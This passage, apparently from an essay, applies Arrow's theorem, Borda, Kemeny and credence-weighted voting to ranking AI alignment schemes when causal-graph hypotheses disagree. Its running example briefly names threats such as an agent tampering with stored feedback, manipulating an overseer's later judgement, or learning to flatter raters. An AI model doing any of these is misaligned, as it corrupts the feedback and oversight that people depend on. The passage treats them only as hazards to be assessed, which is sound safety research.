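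In that model, a theory is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and data are also a set of possible worlds. A theory fits the data better the closer its nearest world is to one that the data allow, and it is simpler the less complex its simplest world is. Three worlds yield seven theories, one for each non-empty set. If the data can be any non-empty set drawn from nine worlds, there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible bodies of data and so at most 511 profiles. Seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings, so an unrestricted domain with two criteria would contain 47,293², or 2,236,627,849, profiles.

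Two constraints account for the gap. The simplicity ranking never changes, because it depends only on the theories, while new data can change which theory fits best. The rankings by fit are also limited, because a theory can never fit better than one that allows all the same possibilities and more. For example, the best straight line can never fit a set of points better than the best parabola, because a straight line is a limiting case of a parabola.

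The restriction is even tighter for causal graphs, because every graph has a fixed ranking, whereas only one of the two voters in Morreau's model does.

### What a smaller domain rescues

In his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted that criteria such as simplicity have fixed rankings and that an unrestricted domain is therefore inappropriate. But he pointed out that Arrow's other conditions also conflict on many smaller domains, so Morreau would have to show that the domain for theory choice is not one of them. At the time, Okasha knew of no theorem that covered the case where one ranking is fixed and the others can vary.

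Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, used an earlier theorem by Toyotaka Sakai and Masaki Shimoji to settle the question. On such a domain, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Suppose an analyst has finished the diagrams for H1, which rank A > B > C, but not those for H2 and H3. The analyst could decide in advance to put A first, as H1 does, and let H2 settle the order of B and C. This rule always gives a ranking. It respects unanimity, because the hypotheses can never all rank B or C above A. It compares the schemes pair by pair, and neither H1 nor H2 determines the order of every pair.

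The rule is hardly a compromise, though, since H3 has no influence. Nguyen proved a similar result for every rule that meets the conditions on a domain of this kind, provided the rankings contain no ties. For any three options, either the voter with the fixed ranking decides the order of at least one pair, or some other voter decides the order of all three. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, a later review of the debate, counts this result in Morreau's favour. That is correct about whether the conditions are consistent, but the rules that meet them divide up power over the pairs instead of weighing the voters' rankings against each other.

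Nguyen thinks such a rule can be reasonable in science. Scientists could sort theories into broad bands by simplicity, then rank the theories within each band by accuracy. This would keep overly complicated theories from winning by fitting errors in the data. An equivalent rule for alignment schemes would need a reason why one hypothesis should determine the broad order. One reason might be that the hypothesis includes only arrows that engineers have verified in the system's code. In the running example, there is no such reason to favor any of the three hypotheses.

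### How each verdict becomes a precedent

If there is only one profile, independence of irrelevant alternatives has no effect, since it compares the results for two profiles. An analyst can then easily satisfy Arrow's other conditions. In the running example, the ranking A > C > B satisfies unanimity because the graphs don't all prefer the same scheme in any pair. No graph is a dictator, because the ranking goes against H1 and H2 by putting C above B, and against H3 by putting A above C.

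B > A > C, C > B > A and a three-way tie all pass the same test. The conditions allow the analyst to rank the schemes but give no reason to prefer one of these results. Symmetry, however, favours the tie. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout turns H1's ranking into H2's, H2's into H3's, and H3's into H1's. The profile as a whole is unchanged, so a rule that treats all hypotheses alike and all schemes alike must rank the three schemes equally.

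Impossibility theorems also exist for a single profile. Robert Parks proved one in 1976, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to ignore the identities of the options. If the hypotheses split over X and Y exactly as they split over Z and W, a neutral rule must rank both pairs the same way. These theorems apply only if the profile has enough options, ranked in varied enough ways, for the same split to recur. In the running example no split recurs, so neutrality has no effect.

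Morreau proved a version of this kind for theory choice. He calls a domain rich if, for every combination of rankings the criteria could give three options, some profile in the domain gives that combination to some three options. The three options can differ from one combination to the next, so no theory's simplicity has to change. On a rich domain with finitely many criteria, every rule that always gives a ranking and satisfies neutrality and weak Pareto has a dictator. Even Morreau's miniature science contains such a domain, with 12 theories and 52 bodies of data.

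For three hypotheses without ties, the running example provides most of a proof. A neutral rule cannot follow the majority on all three pairs from A, B and C, so there are two possibilities.

The rule might follow one hypothesis against the other two on some pair. Say it follows H1 and puts A above C. By neutrality, it must now follow H1 on every pair where H1 disagrees with both of the others. Suppose that three new schemes arrive and the hypotheses rank them as follows:

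- H1: D > E > F
- H2: E > D > F
- H3: E > F > D

The rule must rank D above E by the precedent and E above F by unanimity, so it must rank D above F. Here it follows H1 and H2 against H3, which sets a second precedent. Repeating the argument with another three schemes and the roles of H2 and H3 exchanged shows that the rule must also follow H1 and H3 against H2. The rule therefore matches H1's ranking of every pair, however H2 and H3 rank it, so H1 is a dictator. The same reasoning applies if the rule originally followed H2 or H3 alone.

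Alternatively, the rule might declare A, B and C tied. That sets the precedent that a pair is tied whenever H1 disagrees with both H2 and H3. If H1 ranks E > D > F, while H2 and H3 both rank D > F > E, the precedent makes E tied with both D and F. But every hypothesis ranks D above F, so the rule must too, and the result is not a ranking.

This proof uses at most eight sets of three schemes: the original three, two for each hypothesis that might become the dictator, and one for the three-way tie. So a single list of 24 suitable schemes is enough to rule out every neutral, non-dictatorial rule for three hypotheses, even though each hypothesis's ranking is fixed.

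In principle, causal graphs can produce a rich domain, even if the hypotheses are nested, because nested hypotheses can still produce any list of rankings. We would have to investigate whether real alignment schemes are varied enough, and Morreau leaves the corresponding question about real science open.

Neutrality is also debatable. The economist Paul Samuelson attacked it because it forces a rule to ignore everything about the options except how the voters rank them. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking a little money from Peter to give to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. They would vote the same way if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so a neutral rule must approve the transfer in both cases or in neither.

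A similar problem can arise with graphs. The hypotheses might split two to one over a pair of schemes where the main danger is tampering with a log, and split the same way over a pair where the main danger is manipulation of the overseer's beliefs. An analyst may want to be more cautious in the second case. Neutrality forbids this, because it requires the ranking of each pair to depend only on which hypotheses favour which scheme. Morreau grants that the balance between fit and simplicity can differ between ecology and physics, but thinks a principled procedure should at least treat sufficiently similar cases alike.

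### One decision or a standing procedure

How much these theorems matter depends on what the vote is for. An analyst who must choose among A, B and C once, using hypotheses already drawn, has only one profile, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. The single-profile theorems apply only if the list of schemes is long and varied. The analyst's difficulty is that the example is symmetric, so there is no good reason for any result except a tie.

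Such an analyst may still want to check a few other profiles, in case some of the diagrams contain a mistake. Suppose the training set and reward model in scheme A are really a single component. A's counts would then be 0, 2 and 2 instead of 0, 3 and 3, and it would tie with C under both H2 and H3. A would beat B by two to one, B would beat C by two to one, and A would beat C by one to none with two ties, so the majority ranking would be A > B > C. Checking for errors like this requires a rule that works on a handful of neighbouring profiles, far fewer than Arrow's theorem requires.

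A funder or regulator might instead want a standing procedure for ranking whatever schemes developers propose, using whatever hypotheses researchers find plausible at the time. This is closer to the situation Arrow had in mind. He required an unrestricted domain because people may have to choose a rule before they know which rankings it will combine, and the funder or regulator is in the same position.

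Even so, Arrow's theorem does not apply directly, since it holds the options and voters fixed while the voters' rankings change. In the regulator's case, the rankings change because the schemes and hypotheses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for ordinary elections, if no rule works well even with one fixed set of candidates and voters, presumably none works well when both keep changing. That inference fails for graphs, because a fixed set of schemes and hypotheses allows only one profile, and many rules can handle it.

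Another way to connect Arrow's theorem to this case is to treat A, B and C as labels that the regulator attaches to new schemes each time. Then any ranking of the labels might occur, even though each scheme's own ranking is fixed. Morreau rejects this reading of the theorem, warning that it invites confusion, and Okasha agrees. Under this reading, unrestricted domain comes to mean richness. Independence comes to mean neutrality, because a rule that uses only the labels must treat two pairs of schemes alike when the hypotheses split over them in the same way.

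Morreau's result is therefore more relevant to a regulator. It matters because a public body has strong reasons to want neutrality. If one developer's scheme loses on a two-to-one split and another's wins on the same split, the first developer will expect an explanation. The regulator could answer that the dangers differ in severity, but it would need a stated method for comparing them, which the rankings do not provide.

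Replacing the hypotheses from time to time doesn't remove the problem either, because the dictator would then be a position on the list instead of a particular hypothesis. For example, if the rule always adopts the ranking of the most credible graph, the top position is the dictator, even though a different graph may hold it each year.

The regulator could escape Arrow's theorem if the schemes it deals with are not very varied. It could check this by ranking past proposals under its current hypotheses and testing whether the rankings satisfy Sen's condition. Passing this test would be encouraging, but a new kind of scheme could change the result.

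### A simpler impossibility

If H1 ranks A above C and H2 ranks C above A, no single ranking can agree with both. This is easy to confuse with Arrow's theorem, but it is a simpler fact that requires only two schemes and two hypotheses and doesn't involve cycles.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) develops this fact into a theorem about explanations of machine-learning models. Analysts often rank a model's inputs by how much each contributes to its predictions. When two inputs are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio, a model can rely on either one, so retraining the model from a different random starting point can reverse their order. The researchers found this instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

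They define three properties of a ranking of inputs. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model relies more on the first, stable if it stays the same whichever model training happens to produce, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs. The proof is short. Suppose that one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

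Causal graphs are a close parallel, with hypotheses in place of models and schemes in place of inputs. Caraker and colleagues extend the reasoning to causal discovery when the available data cannot distinguish between several candidate graphs.

Arrow's conditions are much less demanding than faithfulness to every model. They require the overall ranking to agree with the hypotheses only when the hypotheses are unanimous. Suppose two hypotheses rank A > B > C and a third ranks C > B > A. No ranking is faithful to all three, so the simpler impossibility applies. Yet the majority ranking is A > B > C, with no cycle. The third hypothesis is outvoted, as some voters are in any election, but Arrow's theorem is about whether the winning verdicts form a consistent ranking.

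The remedies differ too. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness and reporting ties. They average each input's importance over many separately trained models, so that inputs with no lasting difference in importance tie. In tests on artificial data, rankings from single models reversed pairs of correlated inputs 16% to 19% of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3% to 4%.

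Allowing ties does not avoid Arrow's theorem in the same way, because the theorem already allows them in the overall ranking. If a rule ties two schemes whenever the hypotheses disagree, it can tie E with both D and F while every hypothesis ranks D above F, as in the proof above. An analyst could publish such a result as a partial ranking, which lists only the unanimous comparisons and leaves the other pairs undecided, but that list would be empty in the running example.

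A tie also means something different when the voters are causal graphs rather than retrained models. If equally good retrained models disagree at random about how to rank two inputs, a tie accurately reflects that the inputs are equally important on average. Causal graphs are competing hypotheses about the same world. In the running example, no hypothesis gives A and C the same count, so it would be wrong to read a tie between them as evidence that they are equally safe, whichever hypothesis is true.

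## Should every graph get an equal vote?

So far each structural hypothesis has had one vote. Citizens have equal votes because each has a claim to a say in decisions that affect them, and they keep that claim even when they are wrong. Causal graphs have no such claim. Also, at most one of H1, H2 and H3 can be true. Counting their votes makes sense only if it helps to find the scheme that is actually safest.

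Researchers have noticed the same difference in other fields where the voters aren't people. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, treat the tasks in an AI benchmark as voters that rank models. They point out that the tasks need not have equal weight, and suggest that two tasks testing nearly the same skill should share some of their weight. Climate scientists often average the projections of many computer models with equal weights, a practice known as model democracy. The climate science blog RealClimate (2018) noted that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change almost always used this practice, although nobody thinks it is optimal.

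An analyst might still defend equal votes by saying that they don't know which graph is right, or by assuming that the graphs' errors are independent and so tend to cancel out.

### Duplicate and omitted graphs

Suppose the analyst uses the Borda count, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. In the running example each scheme gets 3 points, so all three tie. Now suppose the analyst draws H1 twice, once with a node for the temperature of the data centre. The temperature doesn't affect any path from the agent's actions to its reward, so both versions rank A > B > C. But the list now contains four graphs, two of which put A first.

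| Graphs on the list | A | B | C | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | three-way tie |
| H1 in two versions, H2, H3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| H1, H2 in two versions, H3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | B |
| H1, H2, H3 in two versions | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |
| H1, H2, H3, H4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | A |

Any of the three schemes can win, depending on which graph the analyst draws twice. Pairwise majority has the same weakness, as the earlier example with two duplicates showed.

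The last row adds H4, the omitted hypothesis that has e2 but not e1 and ranks A > C > B. Including it removes the majority cycle and makes A the Borda winner. With equal votes, the analyst must give H4 either no influence or as much as any other graph, even if it deserves something in between.

These results undermine the argument from ignorance. If H1, H2 and H3 are equally likely, e1 has a probability of two-thirds, because it appears in two of the three graphs, and e2 has one of one-third. Adding H4 changes both probabilities to one-half. An analyst who claims to know nothing about the arrows has therefore assigned them specific probabilities, which depend on which graphs are on the list.

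Climate science shows that duplication can matter in practice. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project collects projections from modelling centres around the world. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) explains that the project's latest collection has over 60 differently named models, but that centres often submit several variants of one model, and some models from different centres share source code. When the researchers allowed only one vote per family of similar models, the median estimate of climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) fell by 0.43 °C. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) also sorts the models into families, by tracing their ancestry. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium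 (2024), the three largest families make up about 70% of the latest collection, up from 52% of the previous one.

One remedy is to make copies of a graph share one vote. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies the problem of copies in online news feeds, where someone can post thousands of variations of one message. When the duplicates are exact, each group of copies gets one equal share of the vote, which its members divide. The two versions of H1 would each get one-sixth of the vote, restoring the three-way tie.

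Near-duplicates are harder, because similarity is a matter of degree. The researchers start from a measure of distance between items. They choose a cut-off, link every pair closer than that, and treat items with exactly the same links as copies. They then average the resulting weights over many cut-offs. This limits how much weight anyone can gain by adding close variants of an item, however many they add.

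The method requires a measure of distance between causal graphs, and a good one is hard to find. Counting the arrows that differ doesn't work, because H1 and H2, which differ by one arrow, can come out as close together as two versions of H1 that differ only over the temperature of the data centre. If the analyst instead compares the rankings that the graphs imply, two quite different causal theories that both favour A would count as near-copies, and the analyst would discount their agreement. Merrifield and colleagues describe a similar worry about an earlier method of weighting climate models, which was that the models would agree more as they improved and the method would treat that agreement as copying. Its developers responded by using separate sets of variables to judge how good a model is and how closely it resembles the others.

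### Graphs as witnesses

Copies would matter less if each graph were separate evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem describes when a vote combines separate evidence well. Suppose voters judge which of two options is better, each is right with the same probability above one-half, and their errors are independent. A majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 voters is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

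The economist Peyton Young extended this idea to whole rankings. According to *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990), Condorcet believed that one option is objectively best, another second-best and so on, and that voters sometimes misperceive this order. A voting rule should therefore select the order most likely to be correct. If every voter judges every pair with the same accuracy and makes independent errors, that is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Kemeny's rule selects this order.

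In the running example, the three hypotheses make nine pairwise judgments in total. The rankings implied by H1, H2 and H3 each disagree with four of these judgments, and the other three possible rankings each disagree with five, so Kemeny's rule gives a tie between the rankings of H1, H2 and H3. If the judgments are 60% accurate and all six rankings were equally likely to begin with, each of the tied rankings has a 20% chance of being correct, and each of the others has about 13%. That leaves a 40% chance that none of the hypotheses implies the correct ranking, even though this chance would be zero if one of the hypotheses were true.

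The calculation goes wrong because it treats hypotheses as independent witnesses, who corroborate each other when they agree. A is safer than B under both H1 and H3, but that is no evidence that either hypothesis is true. If the three hypotheses are equally likely, the probability that A is safer than B is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, because A is safer exactly when H1 or H3 is true. Listing more hypotheses only divides the same total probability into smaller parts, so it doesn't make the majority more reliable the way more witnesses would.

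The jury theorem would be more relevant if the voters were analysts. Suppose seven analysts studied the same schemes separately and each drew the graph they believed to be correct. If five of them included e1, that would be some evidence for e1, provided their errors were reasonably independent. This is doubtful for alignment schemes, because Everitt's group drew many of the best-known diagrams, and people who share a notation and read one another's papers are likely to overlook the same arrows. The running example has no independence, because one analyst drew one set of diagrams and then switched two arrows on and off. Scheme C has two unsafe nodes under every hypothesis, but this reflects a single judgment by that analyst.

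Extra graphs from the same team add little, even if each team is fairly reliable. Suppose three teams produce eleven graphs, five from one team and three from each of the others. Each team has an independent 60% chance of being right about a pair of schemes, and all of its graphs share its errors. The majority is then right only when at least two teams are right, which happens 65% of the time, the same as if each team had drawn one graph. If one team draws six of the eleven graphs, it decides every vote, and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

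Reto Knutti and colleagues found a similar limit for climate models, according to RealClimate. Averaging several models gives better results than using one, but the improvement stops after 10 or 15 models, which would not happen if the models were independent and unbiased. Knutti and colleagues argue in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that the models now depend on one another enough to justify abandoning strict model democracy.

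### Votes in proportion to credence

An alternative is to weight each hypothesis by how likely it is to be true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, do this for someone unsure which moral theory is correct, treating the theories as voters and weighting each theory's vote by the person's credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to that credence.

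Weighting votes by credence solves the problem of exact copies. If H1 has a credence of one-third and the analyst splits it into two versions, the versions must share that third, because together they cover the same possibilities as H1. To get a weighted Borda score, we multiply the points from each hypothesis by its credence and add the results. Each scheme scores 1 before the split and 1 after it. The scores don't depend on how the two versions divide the credence, because both rank the schemes the same way.

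It is better to derive the credences from the causal questions than to divide them equally among the listed graphs, which would again give every graph an equal vote. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent's actions can reach the stored feedback (e1) and a 30% chance that its outputs can change the overseer's later judgment (e2). If the two questions are independent, the credences are 28% for H1, 42% for H2, 18% for H3 and 12% for H4. Adding a node for the temperature of the data centre does not change these figures. This approach also makes it harder to omit H4 by accident, because the analyst would need a reason to think that e2 never occurs without e1.

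Small differences in credence can still decide the result. If H1 has 34% and H2 and H3 have 33% each, the Borda scores are 1.01 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.99 for C. Few analysts could justify a difference of one percentage point, so this result should count as a tie. An analyst should report a winner only if the same scheme wins across the range of credences that seem reasonable.

Credences in the listed hypotheses should add up to 100% only if the analyst is certain that one of them is true. Otherwise, the analyst should reserve some credence for the possibility that all of them are false. That possibility implies no ranking, but the analyst can work out how much it could affect the vote. In the running example with equal credences, two-thirds of the credence supports each majority verdict. If the analyst reserves less than 25%, each verdict still has more than half the total, so no omitted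 hypothesis could reverse any of the verdicts or break the cycle they form.

For example, if H4 takes credence equally from the other three hypotheses, the majority cycle continues until H4 reaches 25%. But the Borda count puts A first as soon as H4 has any credence, because the other three hypotheses produce an exact tie.

### Following only the most credible graph

An analyst who has credences in the graphs could skip the vote and adopt the ranking of the most credible graph. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the corresponding rule for moral theories, which they call My Favorite Theory. One of their main objections is that its result depends on how we divide the theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism that permits killing one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories,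 and she gives each of them 30%. Both permit the killing, but the most credible theory is now the one that forbids it.

Splitting a graph can likewise change which scheme comes first. Suppose H1 has 40% credence, H2 has 35% and H3 has 25%. H1 is the most credible graph, and it puts A first. If the analyst splits H1 into two versions with 20% each, H2 becomes the most credible graph and B comes first instead. Dividing the credence between duplicates protects a weighted vote from them, but here it causes the change in ranking.

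The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a version of the rule that counts two theories as one if the decision-maker is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. An analyst could similarly combine all graphs that rank the schemes the same way. That works until someone proposes a new scheme, D, that the two versions of H1 rank differently. The two versions would then count as separate hypotheses, which could change the recommended choice among A, B and C even though those schemes have not changed.

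MacAskill and colleagues add that dividing theories so finely can make a very unlikely theory decisive. Imagine someone who is 98% sure of a general moral view but unsure about one detail that matters only in rare cases. This person divides the 98% equally among 98 versions of the view. A rival theory with 2% is then the favourite, and the person must follow it even when its recommendation is wrong according to all 98 versions.

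The rule also ignores everything below the top of the list. In another of their cases, a judge has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options A > B > C, 34% in one that ranks them B > C > A, and 31% in one that ranks them C > B > A. The favourite theory recommends A. But B has a 65% chance of being better than A and a 69% chance of being better than C, and no theory ranks B last. If these were alignment schemes, A would be an odd choice for a cautious analyst, since it has a 65% chance of being the worst of the three.

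In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson later found another problem with the rule. Over a series of choices, it can lead to results that are worse in expectation than those of the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all credible. The Borda count and other methods that avoid comparing amounts of value between theories have the same problem.

If one graph has more than half of the total credence, a weighted majority vote matches its ranking of every pair of schemes, except pairs it ranks as equal. Voting can therefore give a different result from following the most credible graph when no graph has more than half of the credence, which is also when cycles can occur.

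### Likely dominance

Decision theorists have studied credence-weighted majority under another name. In 1997 Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Henri Prade proposed a rule for choosing between acts without putting numbers on how good their outcomes are. Under their rule, one act is preferable to another if the states of the world in which it does better are jointly more likely than those in which it does worse. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, call this likely dominance and note that it rests on an analogy with voting. The rule is credence-weighted majority if the acts are alignment schemes, the states are structural hypotheses, and the likelihoods are credences.

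*Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 1999) shows that the rule can produce a Condorcet cycle. Its example has three acts, three equally likely states, and the same pattern of rankings as the running example. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the cycle disappears.

In the running example, the weighted vote produces a cycle if every hypothesis has less than half the credence. Only H2 ranks B above A, so A beats B if H2 has less than half. Similarly, B beats C if H3 has less than half, and C beats A if H1 has less than half. If one hypothesis has more than half, the result is that hypothesis's own ranking, so the weighted vote never produces a compromise.

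Including H4 does not necessarily help. With the credences worked out above from the two causal questions, the probabilities are:

- 58% that A is safer than B, because A is safer unless e1 is present without e2.
- 70% that B is safer than C, because B is safer exactly when e2 is absent.
- 60% that C is safer than A, because C is safer exactly when e1 is present.

This is another cycle, although the analyst's beliefs are consistent. It arises only when the analyst turns "probably safer" into "ranks higher" for each pair of schemes separately.

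Fargier and Perny asked what kind of likelihood would prevent this. They first require that the comparison of two acts may depend only on which act does better in each state. For alignment schemes, this means the comparison must not depend on the number of unsafe nodes or on any third scheme. The condition combines independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. Given a few milder assumptions, they prove that only likely dominance satisfies it, although likelihood need not mean probability. They then require strict preference to be transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.

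The running example shows what this requires. Divide the hypotheses into three groups, X, Y and Z, and suppose that those in X rank A > B > C, those in Y rank B > C > A, and those in Z rank C > A > B. Likely dominance then gives the following results:

- A is above B if X and Z together are more likely than Y.
- B is above C if X and Y together are more likely than Z.
- A is above C if X alone is more likely than Y and Z together.

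Transitivity requires the first two conditions to imply the third. Ordinary probabilities can violate this because they are added together across groups. If each group has probability one-third, any two groups together are more likely than the remaining one, so the first two conditions hold and the third fails.

The implication always holds if a group is only as plausible as its most plausible member, as in possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory. In that case, if X and Z together are more plausible than Y, and X and Y together are more plausible than Z, the most plausible hypothesis is in neither Y nor Z. It must be in X, so X is more plausible than Y and Z combined. Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, confirm that transitivity forces likelihood to have one of the main properties of possibility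 theory.

With likelihoods of this kind, the most plausible hypotheses override the rest. Fargier and Perny prove that there is exactly one group of states that settles a comparison whenever its members agree, and that each member can veto a strict preference it opposes. If the analyst considers H1, H2 and H3 equally plausible, the group contains all three. The group is then the kind of oligarchy Gibbard described, and it leaves A, B and C unranked.

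If the analyst also wants a complete ranking in which ties are transitive, the hypotheses must form a strict hierarchy. The most plausible hypothesis decides every comparison unless it ties the two schemes, in which case the second most plausible decides, and so on. Ordinary credences fit this pattern only if each is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With ten hypotheses, the largest credence must be more than 256 times the smallest.

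A coherent ranking based on this kind of information therefore follows the most credible graph and uses the others to break ties. If H1, H2 and H3 have credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, the result puts A above C because H1 does, despite a 60% chance that C has fewer unsafe nodes. As before, that would be reasonable only if there were some special reason to trust H1. Possibility theory does avoid the problem with duplicates, because two versions of H1 can each be as plausible as the original instead of having to split its plausibility.

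The theorem has a limitation similar to that of the results in the previous section, because it assumes that there is an act for every way of assigning outcomes to states. For three hypotheses and three levels of safety, that means 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 schemes. With a shorter list, the weighted majority may have no cycle, and it never has one when the rankings satisfy Sen's condition. Fargier and Perny considered requiring transitivity only for feasible acts, but found that the problem returns if those acts include every combination of at least three outcomes across at least three states.

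They also considered ruling out cycles without requiring full transitivity. This would be enough to choose a best scheme, but it gives at least one state an absolute veto. They think it is more promising to let the comparison of two acts depend on more than which states favour which act. One way is to set a standard and rank the schemes by how likely each is to meet it. Suppose the standard is at most one unsafe node and the three hypotheses are equally likely. B meets it under two hypotheses, A under one and C under none, so the ranking is B > A > C. If the standard is at most two unsafe nodes, C meets it under all three hypotheses, B under two and A under one, so the ranking is C > B > A.

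This method cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each scheme a single probability. But the result depends on the standard, and the method assumes that having two unsafe nodes is equally bad whichever hypothesis is true. We could avoid choosing a standard by ranking one scheme above another only if it is at least as likely to meet every standard and more likely to meet at least one. In the running example this leaves all three schemes unranked, since A is most likely to have no unsafe nodes, B to have at most one, and C to have at most two.

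The Borda count also drops the condition, because it depends on where the other schemes fall in each ranking. It gives B 1.12 points, A 0.98 and C 0.90 when the credences in H1 to H4 are 28%, 42%, 18% and 12%, where the weighted majority cycles.

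## Borda or majority: what decides between them?

With only two schemes, the Borda count and majority voting always agree, because both put the scheme that more credence supports first. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only voting rule for two options that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any extra vote break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this proof as one of three formal arguments for majority rule.

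The argument carries over to hypotheses with unequal credences if the rule depends only on the total credence on each side. When A and B have 50% each, swapping their names leaves the totals unchanged, so a rule that treats schemes alike must give a tie. If moving any credence from B's side to A's then puts A ahead, A wins whenever its support exceeds 50%. Unlike the jury theorem, this argument doesn't require the voters to be independent witnesses, so it works as well for graphs as for people. Borda and majority can disagree only when there are at least three schemes.

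### Four rules, one set of credences

Suppose an analyst gives 40% credence to H1 (A > B > C), 35% to H2 (B > C > A) and 25% to H3 (C > A > B). Credence-weighted pairwise majority puts A above B with 65% support, B above C with 75%, and C above A with 60%. These rankings form a cycle, so there is no majority winner.

Three other rules do give a ranking. Plurality counts only first places, so a scheme's score is the total credence in the hypotheses that rank it safest. The credence-weighted Borda count works as before. Kemeny's rule still selects the ranking with the most pairwise agreement, but weights each agreement by the hypothesis's credence. For example, A > B > C scores 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80.

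| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |
| Borda | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | B |
| Kemeny (best ranking with this scheme first) | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.50 | A |

Borda and Kemeny use the same pairwise percentages in different ways. A scheme's Borda score is the sum of its support against each of the others, which is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 for B and 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 for A. B's large win over C makes up for its loss to A. Kemeny's rule breaks the cycle by overriding the weakest majority, the 60% that puts C above A. Only H1 ranks A above C, so the result is H1's ranking. On these three rankings, Kemeny's rule always returns the ranking of the most credible hypothesis.

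*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a tennis tournament. One player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points but beats everyone else easily. Majority rules favour the first player and Borda favours the second, and the book concedes that neither answer is obviously right.

It nevertheless recommends Borda for moral theories that only rank options. One of its supporting cases has the same three rankings as the running example, with credences of 30%, 30% and 40%. The book argues that because the rankings are rotations of one another, the one with the most credence should prevail, and Borda gives the same result. But with credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, the same reasoning favours A, while Borda chooses B. The intuition about rotated rankings therefore supports Kemeny's rule better than it supports Borda.

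General principles don't easily separate the two rules either. In *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, Lederer (2024) finds that Kemeny's rule and rules that award points by position satisfy surprisingly similar conditions, and characterizes them together. The differences that matter most here appear when the list of schemes or the credences change.

### What one more scheme can do

Suppose someone proposes A′, which is scheme A with a poorer batch of ratings. Its diagram is the same as A's, so the two always have the same unsafe-node count, and the analyst breaks the tie in favour of A. Every hypothesis therefore ranks A′ just below A, and nobody would choose it. With four schemes, the Borda points are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the scores become:

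- A: 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.05
- B: 1 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.25 = 1.45
- C: 0 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.45
- A′: 2 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.05

A now beats B comfortably, although the ranking of A, B and C under each hypothesis is unchanged. A gains a full point because it ranks above A′ under every hypothesis, while B gains only 0.35 because it ranks above A′ only under H2. Similarly, adding two inferior variants of C would make C the winner, with 2.85 points to B's 2.60 and A's 1.85. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, the economist Klaus Nehring (2018) calls Borda "highly and implausibly sensitive" to inferior options and minor variants. Weighting votes by credence prevents duplicated graphs from swaying the result, but it doesn't prevent duplicated schemes from doing so.

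The other rules have related weaknesses. If H1 ranks A and an exact copy of A equal first and the two split H1's 40%, B wins under plurality with 35%, so the copy hurts A instead of helping it. Adding A′ doesn't change the winner under Kemeny's rule, but adding a C′ just below C changes it from A to B. Ranking A first now means overriding the leads of both C and C′ over A, so B > C > C′ > A scores 4.05 and A > B > C > C′ only 3.95.

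Some majority-based rules do better. Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in the 1980s, accepts pairwise results from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A, which gives A > B > C. Neither A′ nor C′ changes the order of the original three.

A defender of Borda might reply that A′ is not a separate scheme, but it is hard to say what counts as one. Two versions of reward modelling might differ only in how often people give feedback, and that difference could be trivial or could determine whether the agent can learn to flatter them.

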